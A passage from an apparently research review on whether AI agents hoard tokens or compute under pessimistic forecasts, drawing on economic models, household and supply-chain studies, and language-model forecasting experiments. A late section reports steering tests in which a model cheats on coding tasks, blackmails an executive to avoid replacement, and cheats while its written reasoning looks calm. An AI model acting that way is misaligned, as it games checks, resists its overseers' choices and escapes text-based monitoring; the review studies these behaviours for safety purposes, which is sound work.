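The model cannot show hoarding directly, because the agent has no way to buy, request or set aside budget, but it does imply how much an extra unit of budget is worth to the agent. If the assistant has a budget of 10 and one step left, an extra unit is worth 0.95, because there is a 5% chance that the assistant will lose it along with everything else. If it has 300 steps left, an extra unit saves it one request for detail and is worth about 7. A low budget therefore gives an agent a much stronger motive to acquire more when it expects to continue for a long time than when it expects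 to stop soon.

A model of hoarding needs to specify a resource and the price at which the agent can acquire it, because more general results about AI systems and power do not predict how much an agent will acquire. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by how much power they give, so a general tendency to seek power does not predict which one it will choose.

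Xu, Xu and Zhang (2026) study such a model in *Optimal Dividends and Proactive Capital Injection over a Finite Horizon*, although their agent is a firm. The firm's cash reserve has a steady expected inflow but fluctuates randomly. The firm can raise money from investors at any time, at a cost that changes in a known way, or pay money out to shareholders. Under the conditions they examine, the best policy is to raise just enough money to return to a lower boundary whenever the reserve falls below it, and to pay out any excess above an upper boundary.

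Earlier models usually assumed that a firm raises money only when its reserve is empty. Xu and colleagues show that if raising money will become more expensive, the firm may do better to raise some while it still has plenty. They prove that higher future costs, with today's cost unchanged, never lower the reserve level below which the firm raises money or the level above which it pays money out, and may raise both. The firm may therefore raise money earlier and keep it longer. Rising costs are necessary for this early fundraising but don't guarantee it.

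Their numerical examples cover five years and show how much different forecasts matter.

| Change in what the firm faces | Lower boundary at the start | Upper boundary at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Expected inflow falls from 0.08 to 0.02 a year | Rises from 1.38 to 1.68 | Rises from 1.89 to 2.19 |
| Volatility of the reserve doubles | Rises from 1.53 to 1.71 | Rises from 2.04 to 2.64 |
| Cost of raising money midway through rises from about 3 to 4 | Rises from 1.52 to 1.54 | Stays at 2.04 |
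| Cost of raising money today rises from 1.2 to 1.8 | Falls from 1.73 to 1.39 | Stays at 2.04 |

In the first row, the firm expects to receive 0.06 less a year for five years, or 0.30 in total, and both boundaries rise by 0.30. An agent in the firm's position that underestimated its income would therefore hold too much, and the excess would equal its error, as it would under the formula *R* = max(0, *N* − *A*). Expecting higher costs later had very little effect in these examples.

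The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real firm. They also depend on cash left over after five years still being valuable, which may not be true of an agent's leftover tokens. Unlike the assistant, the firm has no limited liability, because it has to refill an empty reserve and can't walk away from its losses. It therefore lacks the assistant's reason to gamble.

### How well the models fit AI agents

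Limited liability tempts an agent to gamble only if a single loss can exceed its remaining budget. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an investor who stakes a fixed share of its wealth on each of a series of favorable bets. If its wealth falls to a threshold, the investor has to stop and pays a penalty. When wealth changes smoothly, the best share to stake is always smaller than it would be without the threshold. It can be larger only if a single loss can take wealth below the threshold by more than the penalty. In one example, an investor who reaches the threshold of 100 is left with 90. A single bad bet could take an investor with 105 down to about 82, so being stopped with 90 leaves it better off.

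An agent that pays for tokens a few cents at a time is closer to the smooth case. It can run out of money, but it can't lose much more than it has, so limited liability gives it little reason to gamble. An agent that trades, signs contracts or changes a live database has more reason to gamble, because one mistake could cost its owner far more than the agent's whole budget.

If stopping is expensive, the investor's best share first shrinks as the horizon lengthens and then partly recovers, because the penalty is paid only once and matters less over a long period of growth. Zhang and colleagues warn that anyone who overlooks the threshold would conclude that the investor becomes more risk-averse as it gets closer to stopping, even though its objective never changes. Experimenters testing language models' attitudes to risk could make the same mistake unless they record how near each model is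 to its limit.

The assumption that an agent stops when its budget is gone doesn't hold for every agent. The search agent in *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) can't search once its budget is gone, but it can still reason and answer. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, an agent's budget only goes down, so it can't earn more by doing well. According to the paper, most training methods let agents overspend and learn from it, sometimes with a penalty. The model of Jarne Ornia and colleagues fits best when an agent has to cover its own costs, such as a trading agent that loses its account when its money is gone.

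### A small test on language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models a simple game. The player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1, and the golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Play stops if the player runs out of money. The researchers told the models to maximize their expected returns and to take as much time as they needed to compute, then asked which coin they would choose first.

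The golden coin pays nothing on average, but a player with $1 can lose only $1. In a three-round game, a player who starts with the golden coin and then plays optimally finishes with about $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for the silver coin. In a ten-round game, the silver coin is better, at $11 compared with $10.

| Models and instructions | Three rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, with time to reason | Golden | Silver |
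| The same three models, told to answer fast and intuitively | Silver | Not reported |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length before answering | Silver | Silver |

The three reasoning models therefore gambled when that was the better choice, but only if they had time to work it out. This suggests that better reasoning could make agents more likely to exploit limited liability. If newer models increasingly calculate averages, as Mikaelson and colleagues think, they should recognize when to gamble more reliably than these models from 2025 and earlier.

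Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the test as a qualitative illustration and make no statistical claims. The models' explanations also give some reason for caution. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full $10 loss in the last round even for a player with less than $10, a mistake it had avoided in the three-round game. It chose the right coin but greatly underestimated the value of starting with the golden coin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the golden coin in the three-round game "after careful calculation", but its answer included no calculation.

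The test also can't detect excessive caution. The silver coin has a higher average payoff and lower risk, so a model that ignores survival would still choose it. A better test would vary the number of rounds and offer a safe coin that pays less on average than the risky one. To test for hoarding, the game would also need to let players buy extra budget.

### Why penalties can fail

When an agent gambles under limited liability, someone else may bear the loss. In the assistant example, the user loses 100 from a very bad answer, but an assistant with a budget of 10 loses only 10. Punishing bad outcomes more heavily doesn't fix this, because the assistant loses 10 whether the developer sets the penalty at 100 or 1,000.

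Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a developer can instead reward a safe alternative, provided that its possible outcomes don't overlap with those of the dangerous action. The assistant's options meet this condition because asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral, which the extreme answer never does. If the developer adds a bonus of more than 8 to the neutral outcome, the assistant with a budget of 10 and one step left will ask for more detail. Without that option, the developer would have no dependable way to rule out the worst outcome at low budgets.

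The bonus makes the assistant safe but doesn't lead it to give the moderate answer, which is best for the user. A larger reward for satisfying the user would not help, because the extreme answer satisfies the user slightly more often. These results assume that the developer sees only outcomes. A developer who could also see which answer the assistant chose could penalize the extreme one even when it succeeded. Letting the assistant's score fall below zero would also remove the protection from losses that makes the gamble attractive.

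Training agents to be risk-averse, as *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes, would only partly solve the problem. At a budget of 10, the extreme answer is more likely to succeed than the moderate one and less likely to end the conversation, so even a very risk-averse assistant would prefer it to the moderate answer. It might ask for more detail instead of giving either answer. The training would also have to work at stakes the agent had never seen. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) found, in experiments on several open models, that risk aversion learned at low stakes can carry over to extremely high ones, but not consistently enough to be a reliable safeguard.

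Developers can also discourage gambling by making the agent plan further ahead. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra steps needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's position divided by the safer action's advantage in survival. A small advantage therefore matters only over a long horizon, which is why the assistant needs well over 100 steps before it stops gambling. But a longer horizon also gives the agent a much stronger reason to hoard, because it makes reserves more valuable. For the assistant with a budget of 10, going from one step to 300 raises the value of an extra unit from 0.95 to about 7.

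## Evidence from households, buyers and budget holders

Economic theory predicts that people hold more in reserve when they expect to earn less or become less certain of their future income. Studies of households support the prediction about uncertainty better than the one about lower expected income. Studies of business buyers and public agencies also find that the rules for sharing supplies and handling unspent money can matter as much as forecasts.

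### Saving before income falls

If people save because they expect to earn less, saving should rise before earnings fall. *Does Saving Anticipate Declining Labor Income?* (Campbell 1986, published in *Econometrica* in 1987) looks for this pattern in quarterly US data from 1953 to 1984. Campbell assumes that households spread their spending evenly over a very long future and can borrow or save at about 1% a quarter. Saving should then equal the sum of all expected future falls in labor income, discounted at that rate.

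By this formula, a household that expects to earn $100 less in every quarter after this one should save about $99 now. If it expects only one such quarter, it should save about $1, because it can borrow the rest and repay it slowly. An agent usually can't borrow tokens, so expecting even one bad day may give it a reason to save.

When saving was higher, labor income tended to be lower in the next quarter. Campbell also compared actual saving with the best forecast of falling income from past saving and income. With one past quarter of data, the forecast's correlation with saving was at least 0.96 on both measures. With five, the correlation dropped to 0.45 on one measure and −0.48 on the other. Formal tests rejected the exact model.

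Later data weakened the result further. Palumbo, Rudd and Whelan (2002), in *On the Relationships between Real Consumption, Income, and Wealth*, extended the series to 2000 and adjusted incomes for inflation using a method that better accounted for durable goods, such as cars, whose relative prices had fallen. They found that higher saving still came before slower income growth in the data up to 1985, but found little evidence of this over the full period. National totals also can't establish why people saved. A rise in interest rates, for instance, could increase saving now and reduce earnings later without anyone having forecast the fall.

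### Income risk and the choice of job

Researchers often measure precautionary saving by comparing the wealth of people in safe and risky jobs. This comparison can mislead because people choose their jobs. Suppose a cautious worker would hold €10,000 in a safe job and €20,000 in a risky one, while a bolder worker would hold €5,000 and €10,000. If the cautious workers all take the safe jobs and the bolder ones take the risky jobs, everyone holds €10,000. A researcher would conclude that income risk has no effect on saving, even though any worker would save twice as much in a risky job as in a safe one.

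Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2005) used German reunification to avoid this problem. East Germans had chosen their occupations under communism, and reunification in 1990 changed how much income risk those occupations carried. Many people whose jobs had civil service status in the West received that status and its security. Their income risk therefore had little to do with their attitudes to risk.

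Civil servants held less financial wealth than other workers in both parts of the country, but the gap was much larger among East Germans, as one would expect if job choice hides part of the effect in the West. Bartzsch (2006) reports in *Precautionary saving and income uncertainty in Germany* that the two economists attributed an estimated 12.9% of West German households' financial wealth to precaution, and estimated that the share would be 22.1% if people had not sorted themselves into jobs. Fuchs-Schündeln (2008) also found that East Germans saved more than West Germans after reunification, and that a model of saving could reproduce the difference only if it included a precautionary motive.

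Bartzsch combined survey data on households' wealth in 2002 with a 2004 measure of their willingness to take financial risks, and estimated that precautionary savings made up about 20% of their net financial wealth. Leaving out attitudes to risk raised this estimate by about two percentage points, whereas Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln's argument implies that it should have lowered it. More risk-averse households in the survey held less wealth, so the direction of the bias is in dispute. Households with uncertain incomes did not hold more housing wealth, probably because a house is slow and expensive to turn into cash.

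Castaldo and Tirelli (2025), in *Subjective income risk and precautionary saving*, studied 1,264 Italian households whose members had estimated the likelihood of various changes in their income. Precaution accounted for only 4–6% of total net wealth. This looks much smaller than the German figures, but total wealth includes homes. For a household with the sample's average wealth of €296,000, 4–6% is about €12,000 to €18,000, compared with average financial assets of €34,000. The survey covered 2012, during a severe economic crisis, yet 43% of the sample reported no income risk.

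In their review *Precautionary Saving*, Lugilde, Bande and Riveiro (2019) found no consensus on how strongly risk motivates people to save. These studies estimate how much people save because of risk, but not whether they save more than the risk justifies, so they show that people keep reserves but not that they hoard.

### Changing forecasts at random

A better test changes people's forecasts without changing their circumstances. *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending* (Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test, a September 2020 survey of about 10,000 households in the six largest euro-area countries. The researchers asked each household for the lowest and highest economic growth it thought possible over the next year. They then told some households that professional forecasters expected growth of 5.6% on average, told others how much the forecasters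 disagreed, and told a third group both. A control group received no information.

The information changed households' average forecasts and their uncertainty by different amounts, so the economists could separate the two effects. A one-percentage-point increase in uncertainty, roughly one standard deviation, reduced monthly spending by about 3.4% after one month and 3.1% after four. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 1.7 points. The effect was strongest among people who worked in riskier sectors or held more of their investments in risky assets.

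Lower average forecasts did not reduce spending. After one month, households spent about 0.8% more for each percentage point by which their growth forecast fell, although this estimate was only weakly significant and shrank by the fourth month. Coibion and colleagues call the effect very small. At 0.8% per point, however, a difference of six points, one standard deviation of households' forecasts, would change spending by almost 5%.

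The experiment is close to the one needed to test the claim about AI agents, but it differs in two important ways. The forecasts concerned the whole economy, not the household's own income. The information also made most households less uncertain, so the experiment mainly shows people spending more as their uncertainty fell. This reduction in uncertainty raised the informed groups' spending by an estimated 0.5–0.8% relative to the control group.

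### Ordering more than needed

A business that expects a shortage can protect itself at its competitors' expense by ordering more than it needs. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) call this the rationing game in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*. By contrast, a household that saves more doesn't usually take anything from its neighbors.

Suppose three buyers, A, B and C, each need 50 units, and the supplier has only 120. It shares them out in proportion to what each buyer orders.

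| Situation | Orders | Total ordered | Units received |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three order what they need | 50, 50, 50 | 150 | 40, 40, 40 |
| A doubles its order | 100, 50, 50 | 200 | 60, 30, 30 |
| All three double their orders | 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 40, 40, 40 |
| Supply is really 200, and a fourth buyer orders the 50 it needs | 100, 100, 100, 50 | 350 | 57, 57, 57, 29 |

Buyer A gains by doubling its order, but if every buyer does the same, each receives only what it would have received had they all ordered what they needed. The supplier sees demand for 300 units when the buyers need 150. If it builds enough capacity for 300, half will be idle when the shortage ends and the buyers go back to ordering what they need.

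In the last row, the first three buyers are wrong to expect a shortage, because 200 units would give all four exactly what they need. Their inflated orders leave the honest buyer with 29 units and give each of them 7 more than they need. The pessimistic forecast has created a real shortage, and anyone who looks only at orders and supply will think the forecast was correct.

When supply is 120, a buyer has to order 43% more than each of the other two to receive its full 50 units. They can't all do that, so orders would rise without limit if ordering were free. In Lee and colleagues' model, retailers limit their orders because the manufacturer's output is uncertain, and if it is ample, a retailer has to take everything it ordered, including what it can't sell. Lee and colleagues prove that retailers still order at least as much as they would if they were sure of full delivery.

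Inflated orders are hard to recognize from order data alone. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* analyzes the rationing game as one of four reasons why orders can vary more than sales. The others are forecast revisions, batch ordering and price changes. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, an article for managers by the same economists, describes Procter & Gamble executives who were surprised by how much distributors' orders for Pampers diapers varied when retail sales were fairly steady. Any of the four causes could produce this pattern.

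Lee and colleagues recommend that suppliers share scarce goods according to past sales, which can reduce the incentive to inflate orders. But if compute were shared among AI agents according to past use, an agent that expected a shortage could waste tokens beforehand to secure a larger share.

### Budgets that expire

Many public agencies lose whatever money they haven't spent by the end of the fiscal year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney, 2017) found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week before it. Information technology projects from that last week also had substantially lower quality ratings.

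In Liebman and Mahoney's explanation, an agency that is unsure what it will need holds money back as a precaution for most of the year, then rushes to spend it when the emergency doesn't come. Suppose an office keeps 20 of its 100 units for a possible repair in the final month. If nothing breaks, buying anything of value is better than losing the money. If the office could carry the 20 units over, it would buy something now only if that was worth more than what the money could buy next year. The Department of Justice could carry over some unspent funds for information technology, and it had only a small year-end spike in that spending, although a single department is limited evidence.

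The rule for unspent money can therefore reverse the effect of a pessimistic forecast, as it does for tokens that expire at midnight. A manager who expects a smaller budget next year has even more reason to spend if those who set budgets treat leftover money as proof that the office needs less. The timing of a measurement also matters, because an agent with monthly credits might appear to hoard them in the third week and waste them on the last day, even if its forecast hasn't changed.

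### Idle processors

Companies that use AI face a similar choice about GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. A team that releases an idle GPU saves money but might not get another when it needs one. Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour and the team won't need it for 100 hours, so releasing it saves $300. If the team estimates a 10% chance that it can't replace the GPU, and the delay would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $500, so the team keeps it. If the true chance is 5%, the expected loss is $250, and the team should have released it.

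The most widely quoted evidence that companies reason this way comes from Cast AI, which sells software for automating cloud and AI workloads and so benefits when customers worry about waste. Its 2026 data from 23,000 computing clusters put average GPU utilization at 5%, according to TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle*. Cast AI attributes some of this to hoarding. Waiting times for new GPUs are long, and companies think giving up capacity they may not recover is riskier than overpaying for it. Amazon's cloud division gave buyers another reason to keep capacity when it raised the price of one type of reserved GPU capacity by 15% in January 2026.

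The 5% figure doesn't show why GPUs sit idle. Debo Ray, founder of another infrastructure company, DevZero, told TechNewsWorld that fear is the main reason, but also that the teams requesting GPUs are often not the ones paying for them. In the example above, a team that doesn't pay the bill gains nothing from saving $300, so it will keep the GPU however small the risk. The TechRadar opinion article *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* adds that some companies buy GPUs to impress investors, and that training needs many processors for a few weeks and then very few. Its author works for io.net, which promotes a network for sharing idle processors.

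In *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed six months of records from one Alibaba cluster with 155,410 GPUs used by 81 departments. To cover daily peaks, equipment failures and special events, departments reserved more capacity than they usually needed, and the idle reserve reached up to 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight. Li and colleagues attribute these reserves to keeping services running safely and do not report that departments feared losing their GPUs for good.

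Many of the idle GPUs were not being held in reserve. Some were scattered across machines in numbers too small for the waiting jobs, had too few CPUs alongside them, or were in the wrong part of the network. Low utilization also doesn't always mean that a GPU is free. The median GPU serving live requests used only 6% of its computing capacity, but services that generate text or images often fill a GPU's memory while leaving most of that capacity unused.

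Alibaba let departments lend out idle GPUs, and interrupted lower-priority jobs to return them when the departments needed them back. It also improved the scheduling of those jobs. Together, these changes raised the share of GPUs allocated to work from 68% to 93%. This fits the idea that people release resources more readily when they are sure of getting them back, but the better scheduling may have caused some of the increase.

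### Applying the human evidence to agents

The household studies are probably the weakest guide to AI agents. People save to protect their standard of living, which agents don't have, and how much people save also depends on their families, access to credit and social insurance. The best-supported household finding, that uncertainty raises saving, depends on prudence, which an agent lacks if it only maximizes its average score.

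Shortage gaming requires only that a buyer wants enough to meet its needs and knows that larger orders bring larger shares. The same arithmetic therefore applies to three coding agents asking a scheduler for compute.

Agents may not face the same penalties as people, though. A manager who releases a GPU too early might be blamed for an outage and suffer professionally, a risk that an agent doesn't face. But its developers can create the same incentive by penalizing unfinished tasks and ignoring idle compute. Language models have also learned from a great deal of human writing about shortages, so an agent might stockpile because people in its position would, even when doing so wouldn't improve its score.

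## Tests of how language models forecast and react to token budgets

Pessimistic forecasts can explain hoarding by AI agents only if agents make such forecasts. Researchers have asked language models how many tokens a task will take, how many they have already used and whether they can still finish. The answers were usually too optimistic. Other experiments studied models that seemed to expect a shortage or were instructed to expect one.

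### Forecasts made during a task

Lin and colleagues ran the most detailed test of forecasting. They let an agent work through a task with no budget limit and recorded each step and how many tokens it used. They then replayed the recording to the same model, stopping after each step to ask how many more tokens the agent would use. The model could give a range or declare that the agent could no longer succeed within its budget. The researchers then checked each forecast against the rest of the recording.

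The tests included five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B) in four settings. The last column covers runs that eventually succeeded.

| Setting | The agent's task | Budget | Ranges that contained the true figure, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes to their targets on a grid | 2,500 tokens | 9% to 46% |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that take several searches | 3,500 tokens | 0% to 37% |
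| SWE-bench | Fix reported faults in real software | 160 turns | 7% to 44% |
| Warehouse | Manage a company's stock for 24 weeks | Money, time and storage space | 17% to 50% |

In all 20 pairings of model and setting, the ranges that missed the true value were more often too low than too high. An agent with this bias would keep too small a reserve. If the agent with the database job forecasts that tomorrow's work will take 400,000 tokens and it takes 500,000, the agent will have set aside 100,000 too few. Within a setting, the weaker models were more optimistic.

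Some forecasts were pessimistic, though. Overestimates became more common as runs went on, although underestimates remained the majority. On runs that later succeeded, the models wrongly declared the task impossible in between 2.2% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 6.6% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of forecasts. An agent that acted on such a forecast would abandon a task it could have finished, but would have no reason to hold on to its tokens.

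The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that ended in failure, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used, and they predicted it much less often only in the last fifth. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model declared it impossible would save 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In these settings, then, the more common error was predicting success too often, which wastes tokens that an agent could have returned to others.

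Training improved a model's predictions of whether it would finish a task more than its estimates of how many tokens it would need. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, predicted whether a Sokoban run would succeed with 25.5% accuracy before fine-tuning and about 90% after. Its estimated ranges contained the true token count 10.5% of the time at first and only 47% of the time after further reinforcement learning. The 47% that Lin and colleagues describe as a cap applies to one model playing Sokoban. After similar training, the share was 57% on Search-R1 and 79% for Warehouse costs, while two other small models scored 0% on Sokoban. Wider ranges are also more likely to contain the true figure, so fixed ranges of 1,000 tokens did so more than 90% of the time, but they were too imprecise to plan with.

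Models trained in one setting kept only 17–36% of their score when they made forecasts in another, so a developer can't assume that an agent that forecasts well in one job will forecast well in the next.

### Forecasts made before the work starts

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models try to fix each of 500 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified four times. In separate sessions, the same models estimated how many tokens they would use to fix each bug, without attempting the fix. They could inspect the code and run preliminary commands to make the estimate.

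Every model underestimated how many tokens it would use. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of the tokens it would write, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. The models did worst at forecasting input tokens, the text an agent reads. These make up most of an agent's usage because the whole history of the task goes back into the model at every step. The forecasts stayed low even when the actual number was in the millions.

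Forecasting is difficult partly because token use varies between runs on the same problem. Across four runs, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and it could be as much as 30 times the lowest. An agent that doubled its own estimate before setting tokens aside might look like a hoarder, but it could easily be right to do so, because needs vary this much and estimates are so low.

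Bai and colleagues also found the excessive token use that one would expect from optimistic agents. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi K2. The researchers suspect that models keep exploring and retrying because they can't reliably tell when a task is hopeless. In the most expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

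Forecasting also uses tokens. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as doing the task, but forecasts by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task. For those two models, carefully forecasting how many tokens a task needs would have been a poor way to save tokens.

A fixed token budget can show whether agents use too many tokens or stop too early. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens in which to turn their own abilities into something cheap that could run at scale. Many used up the budget before submitting their work. Some did substantially better when the researchers let them continue, which suggests they had not reserved enough tokens to finish. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared its work complete early in the run. Leftover tokens had no further use, so it seems more likely that it misjudged its own work than that it was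 conserving tokens.

### Awareness of what is left

An agent also needs an accurate estimate of how much of its budget or context window remains. *Context Language Models* (2026) reports a simple test of how well three models estimate the number of tokens in prompts of different lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to underestimate, which would lead it to overestimate its remaining room. GPT-5.4 came closest. Showing the models a token count improved their estimates, especially when the count appeared close to where they had to answer.

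Developers can therefore correct this mistake fairly easily. Correcting a forecast of a future allocation would be harder, because the allocation depends on what other people decide. None of these studies measured how much compute a model expects to be given in the future, which is the forecast the hoarding claim starts from. The evidence of optimism is about needs and present use, and an agent could be too optimistic about both and still expect too little compute from its provider.

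### Context anxiety in the Tower of Hanoi

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied models that did express worry about running out of context. It credits the term "context anxiety" to Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its main test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks take 127 moves and 12 take 4,095.

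Six models made 1,585 usable attempts at puzzles with 2 to 12 disks, in which they had to write out every move. A language model then checked the reasoning behind each attempt for statements that the full answer would be too long to write.

Igbinedion and colleagues compared attempts by the same model at the same number of disks and found that accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained such worry. Correct answers with worry used about 2,300 more tokens (54%) than correct answers without it. The shortest correct list of moves has a fixed length, so the extra tokens probably went into reasoning. Wrong answers also used more tokens when the reasoning contained worry.

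The models differed greatly in how often a failure involved giving up over length.

| Model | Failures that involved worry about length | Average accuracy on all puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% | 64% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 66% |
| o4 Mini | 20% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 61% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least likely to give up because of length, but it also had the lowest accuracy. It usually attempted the hard puzzles and got them wrong, so a low rate of context anxiety doesn't show that a model is good at the task.

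Igbinedion and colleagues found that models' token estimates were about 24% too high when their reasoning expressed worry and about 19% too low when it did not. They conclude that models overestimate what a puzzle will take and therefore give up before making a real attempt.

That conclusion is doubtful because the researchers asked for the estimate after the model had answered. Their prompt showed the model its finished solution and asked it to count the tokens, excluding the reasoning. The estimates are therefore counts of an existing text, not evidence that the model expected a shortage before it gave up. A simpler explanation is that abandoned attempts leave short answers, and models may guess too high for short texts and too low for long ones. The forecasts that Bai and colleagues collected showed much the same pattern.

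The link between worry and accuracy is also only a correlation. A model that doesn't write out all the moves because the list is too long fails automatically, since the task was to write them out. A model that has already lost track of the disks may also be more likely to write that the list is too long. The automated judges used to detect worry also made errors. In a sample of 50 attempts, they found worry in 21% of those where human readers found none, and missed it in 20% of those where the readers found it.

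Some of the worry was probably justified. The paper says that every puzzle fitted within the models' output limits, but it also estimates that the Claude models used 25 tokens per move. At that rate, the largest puzzles, with 12 disks and 4,095 moves, would take about 102,000 tokens, and the Claude models' limit was 64,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of these puzzles anyway, so the estimate may be too high. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking would have needed about 53,000 of their 60,000 tokens for the moves alone. A model that said its answer might not fit was therefore making a reasonable forecast with 12 disks, but a pessimistic one with 10, where the answer fitted easily.

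### Training the worry away

Igbinedion and colleagues also tried to change the behavior, which gives better evidence about causes. They collected correct solutions from several models, removed those whose reasoning expressed worry about length, and fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on the reasoning that remained. As a control, they trained another copy on the same amount of unfiltered correct reasoning.

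| Puzzle | Original model | After training on worry-free reasoning | After training on all correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Shortest path, 5×5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Shortest path, 7×7 grid | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |

A version trained only on even numbers of disks wrote worried phrases less often on odd ones. The rate fell from 28% to 12% with five disks and from 63% to 34% with seven. That result proves little by itself, because a model trained on text without such phrases will write fewer of them.

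The accuracy figures are more informative. If each level had 30 puzzles, as in the main experiment, the worry-free version solved 25 of the five-disk puzzles, compared with 23 for the original and 14 for the control. The two-puzzle lead over the original could easily be luck, but the 11-puzzle lead over the control probably isn't. Reasoning that contains worry seems to be bad training material. The worry itself may not be the reason, though, because solutions containing worry were also much longer, so removing them left the model with more concise examples. On the 5×5 grids, where the model had to find the shortest path around obstacles, most of the improvement also appeared in the control.

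The six original models also attempted the shortest-path puzzles as a second test. Worry was again associated with lower accuracy, but correct answers with worry were shorter, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi they were longer. The finding about accuracy has therefore held up better than the one about wasted tokens.

### The "desperate" pattern inside Claude

Researchers can also look for signs of pressure in a model's internal activity instead of in its text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. To find the pattern specific to each emotion, they averaged the activity for that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions.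 They stress that such patterns do not imply the model feels anything.

Their evidence about token budgets is a single observation. In a long session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model wrote in its reasoning, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient." At that point the "desperate" pattern became more active and the "happy" pattern less active. The model then wrote that it would continue with the remaining tasks, which is economizing.

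Sofroniew and colleagues found this example by searching more than 6,000 transcripts and reading those in which a given pattern was most active. This method is good at finding striking cases but does not show how common they are. The caption in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the pattern as active "when running low on tokens". Readers could take that as a general finding, but the study did not vary the token budget and measure the result.

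The causal tests involved other tasks. In these, the researchers strengthened or weakened a pattern while the model worked, a technique known as steering.

| Test | "Desperate" pattern weakened | No steering | "Desperate" pattern strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on seven coding tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly | About 5% | Not stated for all seven | About 70% |
| Blackmailing an executive to avoid replacement | 0% | 22% | 72% |

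The blackmail test used an early version of the model because the released one too often recognized the scenario as a test. Strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced both behaviors. Weakening the "nervous" pattern increased blackmail, so suppressing every sign of worry in a model could make it less safe.

The pattern became active when one session had used a lot of tokens, and in separate tests, strengthening it made the model cheat more in tasks where tokens were not the problem. Nobody has shown that a low token budget activates the pattern strongly enough to change what the model does. If it did, these tests suggest that the agent would cut corners, but they give no reason to expect it to save tokens.

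The steering tests also show a weakness in studies that rely on what models write. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model sometimes cheated while its reasoning looked calm and methodical. A search for worried phrases, like the one in the Tower of Hanoi study, would miss such cases. Anthropic suggests monitoring these patterns during training and use as an early warning of bad behavior. Experimenters could also record them in tests of budget forecasts.

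### Stated budgets and hidden caps

The observation about tokens prompted an informal follow-up. The blog post *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* describes 250 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cost about $20 in total. The blogger gave the model five tasks, such as fixing bugs and writing code from a description, under seven conditions. One condition came close to the experiment needed to test the hoarding claim, because it changed what the model had reason to believe about its budget without changing the real limit.

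In that condition, the prompt gave the model a false, pessimistic forecast that it had about 500 tokens left for its response, when it really had plenty. On the task that asked for a written plan before the code, this made the plan 35% shorter relative to the code than when the prompt didn't mention a budget. Every answer on every task was still correct.

By contrast, when the model wasn't told about a 250-token limit, it wrote answers of normal length, and the limit cut off 82% of them. Just 56% counted as correct. The model had no forecast to act on, so it could neither save tokens nor prioritize. The blogger recommends stating a limit in the prompt as well as enforcing it.

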